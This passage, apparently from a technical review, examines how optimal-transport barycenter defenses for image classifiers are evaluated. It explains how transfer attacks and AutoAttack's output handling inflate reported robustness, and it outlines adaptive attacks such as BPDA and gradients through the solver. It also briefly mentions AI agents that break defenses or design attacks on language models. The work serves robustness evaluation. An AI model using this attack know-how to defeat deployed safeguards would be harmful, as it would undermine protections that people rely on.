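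This robustness came with lower clean accuracy, which fell by 1 to 3.6 points in the best runs for all five networks that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned. The three networks originally trained on extra data also lost 1.4 to 3.1 points against the usual attack. Subramanyam's extra epoch mostly raises clean accuracy, as ordinary training on nearly clean images would.

### Barycenters of whole datasets

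Two other lines of work connect barycenters to worst-case training, but they average whole classes of images rather than the brightness within one image. Each image is treated as a single point, so a barycenter of the "cat" and "dog" classes is a new collection of images that lies between the two classes.

Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolation for Robust Learning*, use such barycenters as extra training data. Let $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ be the distributions of two classes, and let $T$ be the optimal transport map that sends one to the other. The barycenters of the two classes form a path. At position $t$ along it, each image $x$ from the first class has moved to

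$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,T(x),$$

and its label has changed from the first class to the second in the same proportion. The method draws a batch from two classes, estimates $T$ with the Sinkhorn algorithm, and tries several values of $t$. It keeps the images for which the current network has the highest loss and trains on them. For photographs, it carries out the interpolation on features computed by another network instead of on raw pixels.

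This procedure has the inner maximization that Subramanyam's epoch lacks, but it searches only along the path between two classes. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues also add a penalty on sudden changes in loss along the path. On MNIST, adding the procedure and the penalty to PGD adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 81.23 to 82.74 percent. On CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, the method had 54.87 percent accuracy against FGSM, compared with 44.82 percent for the best alternative. FGSM takes only one step, so this result does not show how the network would do against PGD.

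The certified results are stronger evidence. They use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a statistical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the majority vote. In one CIFAR-10 setting, barycenter training certified 19.5 percent of test images against large perturbations, up to a length of 1.75, compared with 18.1 percent for the best alternative. But its accuracy on clean images (length zero) was 55.4 percent, about ten points lower than that alternative's.

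García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, prove that barycenters also describe the best possible attack. Let $\rho_i$ be the distribution of images in class $i$, scaled so that its total mass is that class's share of the data. The adversary moves each $\rho_i$ to a new distribution $\tilde\rho_i$ at cost $C$, and a further distribution $\lambda$ must cover all the moved ones:

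$$B=\min_{\lambda,\,\tilde\rho_1,\dots,\tilde\rho_K}\;\lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_{i=1}^K C(\rho_i,\tilde\rho_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda\ge\tilde\rho_i\ \text{for every } i.$$

Here $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is the total mass of $\lambda$. For an attacker with a fixed budget, $C$ is zero if every image moves no further than the budget and infinite otherwise. The lowest error any classifier can guarantee against this adversary is $1-B$.

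The smallest case has two classes with one image each, so each image has a mass of ½. If the adversary can move both images to their midpoint, $\lambda$ can cover both with a mass of ½ at that point. Then $B=½$, and no classifier can do better than random guessing. If the images are too far apart for the adversary to move them to the same point, $\lambda$ needs a mass of 1, and a perfect robust classifier exists. With a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the adversary can make two photographs identical only if they differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value.

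More generally, García Trillos and colleagues show that an optimal attack can always consist of barycenters of at most $K$ training points, where $K$ is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, each barycenter would combine up to ten different photographs. The adversary uses these barycenters to make images with different labels identical, whereas the defense averages two rotated copies of one photograph, which share a label.

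In September 2026, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* added limit theorems to this theory. Researchers know the data distribution only through a finite sample, so the minimum risk they compute varies from sample to sample. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, this variation approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. It also proves that optimal attacks and robust classifiers computed from samples converge to those for the full distribution. One key condition, that the dual transport problem has a unique solution, has been proved only for two classes. The theory also allows every possible classifier, so its minimum risk is a benchmark for adversarial training, not an estimate of what a particular network such as LAS-AT will achieve.

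## Why attacks on the base classifier overstate robustness

The robust accuracies reported in both barycenter papers come from transfer attacks, which don't account for the barycenter step. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues already called adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defenses. The 2023 barycenter paper gives a reason for not running an adaptive attack.

### What the budget limits

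Subramanyam writes that there is "little incentive" to attack the barycenter, because it already lies outside the attacker's budget and would remain outside it if a perturbation were added.

The premise is probably right, since one black border pixel is enough to exceed the budget. But the argument only rules out an attacker who edits the finished barycenter, and no attacker needs to do that. Croce and colleagues apply the budget to the input of the full defense. If $b$ is the barycenter step and $f$ the network, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ such that

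$$f(b(x+\delta))\ \text{returns a wrong label},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

This problem does not include the distance between $b(x+\delta)$ and $x$. The defense creates most of that distance, which does not count toward the attacker's perturbation budget.

Suppose a defense turns every image upside down and classifies it with a network trained on upside-down images. Its output differs from its input by far more than 8/255, so by Subramanyam's reasoning there would be little incentive to attack it. But an attacker can compute a perturbation for the upside-down image, turn it the right way up and add it to the original photograph. The perturbation stays the same size and works just as well. One computed on a network trained on upright images would probably transfer badly, so a transfer test would make this useless defense look robust.

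Unlike turning, averaging removes some perturbations altogether. One example pairs a linear unit whose weights repeat 3, 3, −1, −1 along a row of pixels with a defense that replaces each pixel with the mean of its two neighbors in the row. This defense takes the pixel mean of two copies of the image, one shifted one pixel left and the other one pixel right.

| Perturbation of each pixel by $\varepsilon$ | Output shift per four pixels, no defense | With averaging |
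|---|---|---|
| + + − − (strongest without the defense) | $8\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| + + + + (strongest with the defense) | $4\varepsilon$ | $4\varepsilon$ |

A transfer attack uses the first row, so the averaging appears to protect the classifier completely. An attacker who knows about the averaging can use the second row instead and keep half of the original effect within the same budget. The averaging helps here, but much less than the transfer test suggests.

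The distance between an image and its barycenter may even be a weakness. Adversarial training covers only perturbations within 8/255 of ordinary photographs, and the extra epoch includes no attacked barycenters. Robustness probably carries over to barycenters because they resemble photographs, but the paper does not measure how much.

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, made a related argument for one of the two purification methods Subramanyam compares against. Their method adjusts each input until the network's features agree better across cropped and recolored versions of it. They describe a "lose-lose situation" for attackers, who either ignore this adjustment or use part of their perturbation budget to avoid it. To test this, they maximized $L_c-\lambda L_s$, where $L_c$ is the classification loss and $L_s$ measures the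 disagreement between features. The attack was strongest at $\lambda=0$, where it ignores the defense.

That attack is designed to leave the defense nothing to repair, without targeting the label that the network returns after the repair. Croce and colleagues targeted that label in their retest, and the method lost its advantage.

### AutoAttack scores above PGD

The AutoAttack results are a warning sign that attacks on the base classifier overstate robustness. With the defense, the six CIFAR-10 networks score 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points higher against AutoAttack than against PGD-20. Without it, all six score 2.4 to 4.6 points lower against AutoAttack. The defense also reverses the order of the two scores for all three Tiny ImageNet networks.

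This should rarely happen when AutoAttack runs directly on the defended model. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. One of them is APGD, a self-adjusting form of PGD, and the others can only lower the score further. Croce and Hein found that, with the usual loss, APGD was stronger than the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 networks.

The same reversal occurs in defenses that do not use optimal transport. Mao and colleagues also attacked the undefended network. With their defense, all six CIFAR-10 networks scored 1.8 to 3.7 points higher against AutoAttack than against 50-step PGD. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hedge Defense, the other purification method in Subramanyam's comparison. Hedge changes the input to raise the loss for all classes at once, on the theory that an adversarially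 trained network's prediction is harder to change when it is correct than when it is wrong. With Hedge, seven of eight adversarially trained networks scored higher against AutoAttack than against PGD.

### What AutoAttack returns

Croce and colleagues trace this pattern to the images AutoAttack returns. By default, it returns the original image if the network already misclassified it or no attack succeeded. It also stops once the label has changed. These choices don't affect the score of the network under attack, but they do affect the score of a different model tested on the same images.

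Judging by the published accuracies, the first effect could be large. The RST network classifies 89.69 percent of clean test images correctly, and 59.71 percent after AutoAttack. Subramanyam does not state the AutoAttack settings. Under the defaults, the attack would have changed only the 29.98 percent of images that the network classified correctly before the attack but not after it, and the other 70 percent would have reached the barycenter step unchanged. Across the six checkpoints, the unchanged share would be between 64 and 71 percent.

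PGD normally returns a perturbed image even when it fails to change the label. That image may lie close to the decision boundary, where a preprocessing step can accidentally push it across. Croce and colleagues suggest this is why PGD often beat AutoAttack in the tests of Hedge.

Croce and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a defense that adds a neural-ODE layer, which uses a differential equation to pull disturbed features back toward a stable point. The underlying TRADES network had 53.9 percent robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they tested the defense on images that AutoAttack had generated against this network, accuracy was 60.9 percent, an apparent gain of seven points. They then ran APGD with three loss functions, still attacking the network without the added layer, and tested the defense on the images with the highest loss, including those that had not fooled the network.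 Accuracy fell to 52.2 percent, slightly below that of the underlying network.

A check on Hedge more cleanly isolates the effect of which images the attack returns. One defended network scored 69.2 percent on APGD's default output, which includes only successful perturbations, and 65.9 percent on the highest-loss images. This 3.3-point difference is about as large as the reversals in Subramanyam's results.

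Subramanyam and Raj's experiments with ordinary classifiers show no reversal. Their defense scored lower against AutoAttack than against PGD on all three datasets tested with both attacks. This fits the explanation, because AutoAttack reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0 percent, so every image the network had classified correctly had been perturbed before it reached the defense.

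In a further check, Wu and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to attacked images before an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified them.

| Attack on the ordinary network | Before the noise | After the noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 0.8% | 74.6% |
| FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components | 0.04% | 84.4% |

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so noise removes most of its effect. Noise barely weakens the full AutoAttack, presumably because its PGD versions already succeed on almost every image. On adversarially trained networks, the clean images that AutoAttack returns are therefore more likely to be the main cause of the reversal.

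The experiment also includes a control that the 2022 paper lacks. Noise restored almost as much accuracy against DeepFool as the barycenter, which reached 78.1 percent on a similar network. Against PGD, the noise restored no accuracy, so the barycenter, at 14.62 percent, did better than random noise of this size.

### Comparing defenses on the same network

The reversal is even stronger for CW in the 2023 paper. CW was a stronger attack than PGD-20 on all six CIFAR-10 checkpoints, but the defended networks score 12.7 to 16.2 points higher against CW than against PGD-20. Wu and colleagues observed the same with Hedge on a TRADES network, where accuracy rose from 54.47 to 69.98 percent against CW but only from 55.83 to 58.99 percent against PGD. They conclude that CW is stronger on the network itself but easier to disrupt afterwards because it raises the score of the leading wrong class relative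 to the correct one.

Three papers tested a defense on the RST network, so their results can be compared more fairly. All the figures are for attacks on the network without the preprocessing step.

| Step before the RST network | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, range over the three papers | 62.3–63.2 | 60.9–61.7 | 59.7–60.2 |
| Random noise | 63.47 | 65.90 | 61.89 |
| Hedge Defense | 66.38 | 73.89 | 67.46 |
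| Self-supervised purification (Mao and colleagues) | 64.64 | 63.83 | 67.79 |
| Barycenter, with the extra epoch | 64.38 | 77.08 | 66.20 |

Subramanyam reports that the barycenter defense beats Hedge by 3.1 points under AutoAttack, using a score of 63.10 percent for Hedge. But that is Hedge's worst-case score over nine attacks, which counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under all nine. Hedge scores 67.46 percent under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the barycenter defense. Subramanyam also lists 60.67 percent for self-supervised purification, but that score comes from a weaker TRADES network. On RST, purification scores 67.79 percent, also above the barycenter defense.

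Worst-case scores, which count an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, can lead to a different conclusion even when every attack is a transfer attack. Random noise raised the RST network's AutoAttack score by 1.8 points, but its worst-case score rose only from 60.08 to 60.09 percent. Each attack failed on some images after the noise, but another attack succeeded on nearly as many of them. Subramanyam reports each attack separately, but the saved results could be combined image by image without running new attacks.

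### What happened when attackers included the defense

Better transfer attacks correct only part of the overestimate, because they still target the base classifier without the defense. Croce and colleagues also attacked Hedge and self-supervised purification with the defense included. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Defense and network | Network alone | Transfer, AutoAttack's output | Transfer, highest-loss images | Strongest attack |
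|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE layer, TRADES | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Hedge Defense, RST | 59.2 | not reported | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| Self-supervised purification, RST | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |

Even the improved transfer attack left Hedge with an apparent gain of more than six points. The gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues also attacked the full defense and counted the worst result for each image.

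Croce and colleagues appear to have reproduced self-supervised purification correctly, because their transfer results closely match the 67.79 and 63.83 percent that Mao and colleagues reported. Croce and colleagues processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the test on one graphics processor, and they acknowledge this may have weakened the defense. Five of the nine defenses they retested used networks that were already robust, and none of the five improved on its network.

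Wu and colleagues left Hedge out of their main attacks because they found that including it while generating perturbations can make the attack much weaker. This can happen when a defense is random or hard to differentiate, so a failed attack on the full defense does not prove robustness either. The remedy is to run both kinds of attack. Against Hedge on RST, the attack that included the defense left 59.6 percent accuracy, and adding the transfer attack lowered this to 59.2 percent.

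None of these experiments tested a barycenter defense, so they are only analogies. Hedge and self-supervised purification repair each image using gradients from a network, and both involve randomness. A barycenter comes from a fixed calculation that uses neither, so an attacker should be able to predict it more easily. But averaging copies can remove some patterns whatever the attacker does, as in the four-pixel example, so part of the gain could be real.

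## Attacking the whole pipeline

Neither barycenter paper reports an attack on the full defense, and nobody else appears to have published a test of either defense. Such a test is practical because the code is public and both defenses follow a fixed calculation that an attacker can reproduce. The test should assume the attacker knows the network's weights, the rotation angles and the solver's settings.

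The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most compute, and the result is the worst-case score over all of them. The baseline is the accuracy of the same network, with the same weights and images, without the barycenter step. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Subramanyam's networks gained only 1 to 4 points against PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, so confirming a gain that small would probably take all 10,000 test images.

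### High-loss transfer attacks

The first test is the high-loss transfer attack from the retest by Croce and colleagues, who ran 100 steps of APGD with each of three losses, including one that targets specific wrong labels. As in the retest, the attacker should keep perturbations that fail to fool the base classifier. The attack should also cover images that the base classifier already gets wrong, because the barycenter defense may classify their barycenters correctly. Subramanyam's extra epoch changes the weights, so both the published checkpoint and the retrained network are worth attacking.

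The choice of the attack's loss can matter a great deal. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) defends CLIP using a mirrored copy of each image and copies rotated by 15 and 30 degrees either way. It compares CLIP's internal representation of the image with those of the copies. If the differences all point the same way, it treats the image as attacked and moves the representation in that direction. Across six datasets, CLIP with ATAC averaged 81 percent accuracy when PGD pushed images away from the correct label, but 35 percent when PGD pushed them toward a particular wrong label. Neither attack took the defense into account.

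### Approximating the gradient of the barycenter step

To run PGD on the full defense, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. With $b$ for the barycenter step and $f$ for the network, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(b(x)),y\big)=J_b(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=b(x)},$$

where the Jacobian $J_b$ describes how each pixel of the barycenter responds to each pixel of the input. The other factor is the network's ordinary gradient at the barycenter, which is easy to compute. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues, computes the real barycenter on the way forward and replaces $J_b$ with something simpler on the way back.

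The usual replacement is the identity matrix, which treats the barycenter as if it were the input. Croce and colleagues warn that this can weaken the attack when a defense runs many iterations. The identity can also fail when the defense is a simple average. For example, suppose the defense replaces each pixel with the mean of its two neighbors and feeds the result to the earlier linear unit, whose weights repeat 3, 3, −1, −1. The gradient at the defense's output is always 3, 3, −1, −1, so with the identity, every PGD step adds the pattern + + − −. Averaging cancels that pattern completely, so more steps don't help. If the attacker uses the averaging matrix instead, the gradient becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, and one step finds + + + +, the strongest perturbation available.

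The corresponding matrix for the Beckman defense is the pixel mean of the two rotated copies,

$$A=\tfrac12\,(R_{4^\circ}+R_{-4^\circ}),$$

where $R_\theta$ rotates an image by $\theta$. The pixel mean is linear, so $A$ is the same for every image. Apart from interpolation effects, multiplying by its transpose means rotating the gradient 4 degrees each way and averaging the results. On a CIFAR-10 image, $A$ is close to the identity near the center. At the corners it reverses stripes that repeat every four pixels, so the identity would push such stripes in the wrong direction there.

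If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this attack should use almost the true gradient whenever the exact Beckman solution is the darkened pixel mean, because darkening by a constant doesn't change the derivative. The attacker only has to set the gradient to zero at pixels the defense turned black.

For the 2022 defense, the pixel mean is a useful replacement when the solver stops early, and the identity is useful when it runs to convergence, because the solver's output is then close to the input image.

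BPDA has worked well against other preprocessing defenses. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) retested JPEG compression and BaRT, which applies random blurs, noise and color changes, on four ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255. Against PGD on the base classifier, accuracy was 19 to 41 percent with JPEG and 23 to 31 percent with BaRT. When the attack included the defense, accuracy fell to 0 percent with JPEG on all four networks and to 5 to 11 percent with BaRT. Although *DRIFT* presents a rival defense, its successful attacks are good evidence as long as the images stay within the budget.

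### Gradients through the solver

The attacker can also skip the approximation and differentiate the solver. Each Beckman iteration consists of additions, multiplications, shrinkage and a cut-off at zero. These operations are differentiable except at their thresholds, so standard software can compute gradients through all 200 iterations.

Memory is not an obstacle. The solver keeps 11 values per pixel, so for a CIFAR-10 image it needs

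$$11\times1{,}024\times3\times200\approx6.8\text{ million values},$$

or 27 megabytes at four bytes each. The same calculation gives 108 megabytes for Tiny ImageNet and 1.3 gigabytes for a 224-by-224 image. The software also stores intermediate results within each iteration, so the real figures may be several times higher. An attacker short of memory can save every fourteenth iteration and recompute the rest when needed, which reduces the 27 megabytes to about 4. By contrast, Guesmi and Shafique could not run their BPDA attack on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, because working backward through the model took too much memory.

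Backpropagating through many iterations can make gradients vanish or explode. A convergent solver should not keep amplifying small changes, so vanishing seems the greater risk. But the rotated copies enter the Beckman solver again at every iteration, in the step that adjusts them, so part of the gradient passes through only a few iterations.

The entropic solver may cause more trouble for an attacker, because brightness moves abruptly at the published settings. The gradient barely indicates that brightness is about to move until the dual values of neighboring pixels differ by almost 1. An attacker could raise the entropy weight from 0.02 to, say, 0.1, attack this smoother version, and submit the resulting images to the real defense.

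Attacks that use exact gradients can be noticeably stronger than attacks that use approximate ones. DRIFT is a set of small, trained, differentiable filters. One network protected by it scored 60 percent against PGD with BPDA, which approximates the filters' gradients, but 54 percent against PGD with their real gradients.

To check a computed gradient $g$, the attacker can move the image slightly in a direction $v$ of length 1 and see whether the loss changes as predicted:

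$$g\cdot v\approx\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

Guesmi and Shafique tried ten random directions per image and found median mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008, which they consider small. But their gradients had a median length of 1.67, so for a color image of the usual 224-by-224 size, the slope in a random direction would typically be only about 0.004. The mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slope. Moving along the gradient, where the slope equals the gradient's full length, would be a much better check.

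### Attacks without gradients

If a defense makes gradients useless without making the classifier robust, attacks that don't need gradients should expose it. Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, and RayS uses only the predicted label. Croce and colleagues retested a purification defense with a reported robust accuracy of 79.2 percent. RayS reduced that accuracy to 66.6 percent, exactly the accuracy of the same network without the defense.

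The table gives the estimated time for each attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, assuming 10 milliseconds per barycenter as before. The estimates exclude the network's running time.

| Attack | Barycenters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, five runs of APGD | 5,000 | 1 minute |
| PGD with BPDA, 100 steps | 100,000 | 17 minutes for each replacement |
| PGD through the solver, 100 steps | 100,000, plus backward passes | about 50 minutes |
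| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | up to 5 million | up to 14 hours |

The 50 minutes assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one.

Both barycenter defenses use fixed angles. If a defender drew the angles at random instead, the attacker would need expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at each step. This multiplies the computation per step by the number of draws.

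### Checking that the attacks work

High accuracy under attack can mean that the defense is robust or that the attack is broken. If the attack keeps the best image it has found, giving it more steps should never raise accuracy. Increasing the perturbation budget should not raise accuracy either, and a large enough budget should reduce it to zero.

ATAC fails the budget check. At 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10 percent on CIFAR-10. At that budget, Su and Balogh measured 98 percent for ATAC, up from 92 percent at 4/255. They explain that larger attacks leave a clearer trace of the correct label, which ATAC uses. That may well be why the attack failed, but it means the 98 percent doesn't measure robustness. The 2022 barycenter paper's unexplained CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.17 raise the same doubt.

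A unit test checks the attack on a network with known weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replace the network's last layer and train the new one so that every image has a nearby adversarial example. An attack that often misses these planted examples is too weak to trust on the real defense. For a barycenter defense, the planted example must still differ from the original image after the barycenter step, so a smooth pattern is a better choice than fine stripes.

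### Isolating transport

The controls suggested earlier, including a single rotated copy and a mild blur, should be tested against the same attacks. The cleanest comparison switches off transport and leaves the rest of the defense unchanged. In the Beckman solver, this means fixing all flows at zero, which keeps the same copies, penalties and iterations. In the entropic solver, it means shrinking the 7-by-7 window to one pixel, so that brightness cannot move between pixels and the output is exactly the pixel mean. If robust accuracy stays the same without transport, then transport is not improving robustness.

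Every variant needs its own adaptive attack, because transfer attacks alone can miss large differences in robustness, as DRIFT's ablation illustrates. Guesmi and Shafique trained one version without the two loss terms that make the filters' gradients differ from one another. Against transfer attacks made on the base classifier, their first network's accuracy was 75.7 percent without the terms and 76.2 percent with them. Against adaptive attacks, it was 3.7 percent without them and 53.8 percent with them.

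### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The closest defense that outsiders have tested is probably *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and gives the whole stack to one network. It then makes a separate prediction from each of several layers and combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. This rule rescales the predictions and, in the released code, uses the third-highest score for each class.

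Zhang and colleagues attacked the defense with a budget of 8/255. Each row in the middle of the table adds one change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + a different loss and more averaging | 11.3 | 13.8 |
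| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain mean, attacking that simpler model, and submitting the resulting images to the real defense. CrossMax had been masking useful gradients. The original evaluation had also passed the unit test only 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues used 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but the total drop is about 50 points.

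AutoAttack greatly overstated the robustness of this defense even though it targeted the full pipeline, unlike the attacks in the barycenter papers. The comparison with barycenter defenses is limited, though, because they have nothing like the randomness and CrossMax that caused the overestimate. Subramanyam's networks were also adversarially trained, unlike the ones in this test, so they would probably keep much more of their accuracy. The 2022 barycenter defense has little accuracy left to lose, since it scored only 10.15 percent on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack on the base classifier.

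The first version of the attack ran in several rounds, and a bug made each round measure the 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found perturbations of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. With the default 20 rounds, they could reach 160/255. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake, and the table above comes from their corrected version.

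With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected 13.6 percent because Fort used a stronger version of the defense that combined all 54 layers of the network. Both figures are far below the 47.9 percent estimated with AutoAttack.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network, calling an attacked picture of a house a road and an attacked picture of the sea a mountain. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list, so we can't infer how common such cases are.

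After the bug, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and evaluated them on the original defense with a separate script. The same precaution would suit a barycenter test, with the script also measuring each attacked image's distance from its clean version. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 is exactly eight gray levels, so the attacker can round the pixels to whole levels and save an ordinary image file without exceeding the budget.

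### Adaptive tests of other defenses

Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC adaptively. One attack tried to keep the correction from switching on, and it reduced average accuracy on six datasets from 76.7 to 24.3 percent. A more effective attack deliberately triggered the correction while maximizing the loss of the whole pipeline, and it reduced accuracy to 7.2 percent. ATAC uses larger rotations than a barycenter defense and combines representations instead of pixels, but its results show that a defense built on rotated copies can score high against ordinary PGD and still lose most of its accuracy under an adaptive attack.

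Some test-time defenses keep a small advantage under adaptive attacks. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) switch off the neurons that matter least for the class the network seems to be predicting. They designed adaptive attacks against their own method and still report an average gain of 1.5 percentage points. If averaging rotated copies adds a benefit to adversarial training, a gain of about this size would be plausible.

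AI agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break 51 working implementations of published defenses. A defense counts as broken when an attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. In an early test, the best agent got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. Many of the failures came from steps with no simple derivative. The barycenter solvers have no such steps, since they use ordinary arithmetic in a modern software library.

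In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 37 percent of these defenses and 87 percent of a set of simplified ones. These figures are from mid-2025, so they probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such automated attacks as a minimum test for new defenses.

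Halving clean accuracy would be a poor criterion for a break of the 2023 barycenter defense. Its RST network has a clean accuracy of 90.68 percent, so an attack that reduced accuracy to 59 percent would not count as a break, although it would eliminate the defense's entire gain over the checkpoint.

### Attacks bounded by transport distance

The tests so far use attacks that limit the change to each pixel. A barycenter defense should also be tested against attacks that limit transport distance, because even if other attacks lose their effect in transport space, attacks designed for that space may not. Neither barycenter paper runs such an attack, although Subramanyam and Raj borrow their transport window from the attack by Wong and colleagues.

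A rough calculation shows why averaging may offer little protection against this attack. Suppose the attacker adds stripes with amplitude $a$ that repeat every $P$ pixels. Flattening them takes about $aP/\pi^2$ of transport per pixel. Wong and colleagues found that attacks were highly damaging with a budget equal to moving 10 percent of the brightness by one pixel. In an image at half brightness, that budget allows 0.05 of transport per pixel, so the stripes can have an amplitude of about $0.5/P$. The last column shows the effect of taking the pixel mean of copies rotated by 4 degrees either way, measured ten pixels from the center.

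| Stripes repeat every | Largest amplitude, in gray levels | Amplitude after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 31 | 14 |
| 8 pixels | 16 | 13 |
| 16 pixels | 8 | 8 |

The transport budget allows fine stripes much stronger than the usual eight gray levels, and more than eight levels remain after averaging. Even more would remain closer to the center. A real attack would use a pattern tailored to the network, so these amplitudes do not predict accuracy.

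The test should use a corrected version of the attack. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) found that a procedure carried over from per-pixel attacks could produce images that exceeded the transport budget. They fixed this by enforcing the transport limit and a per-pixel limit together. With larger steps and a different choice of direction, their attack easily broke models that earlier work had defended. Adversarial training against the new attack made models generally robust to earlier attacks, but not to large shifts, rotations or blurring.

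A certified defense also exists for this kind of attacker. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) adds random noise to the flows of brightness between pixels and obtains a guarantee against attacks within a given transport distance. The Beckman barycenter also works with flows but has no such guarantee. Testing both defenses against the corrected attack would show whether the barycenter offers any protection in the transport geometry it is based on.
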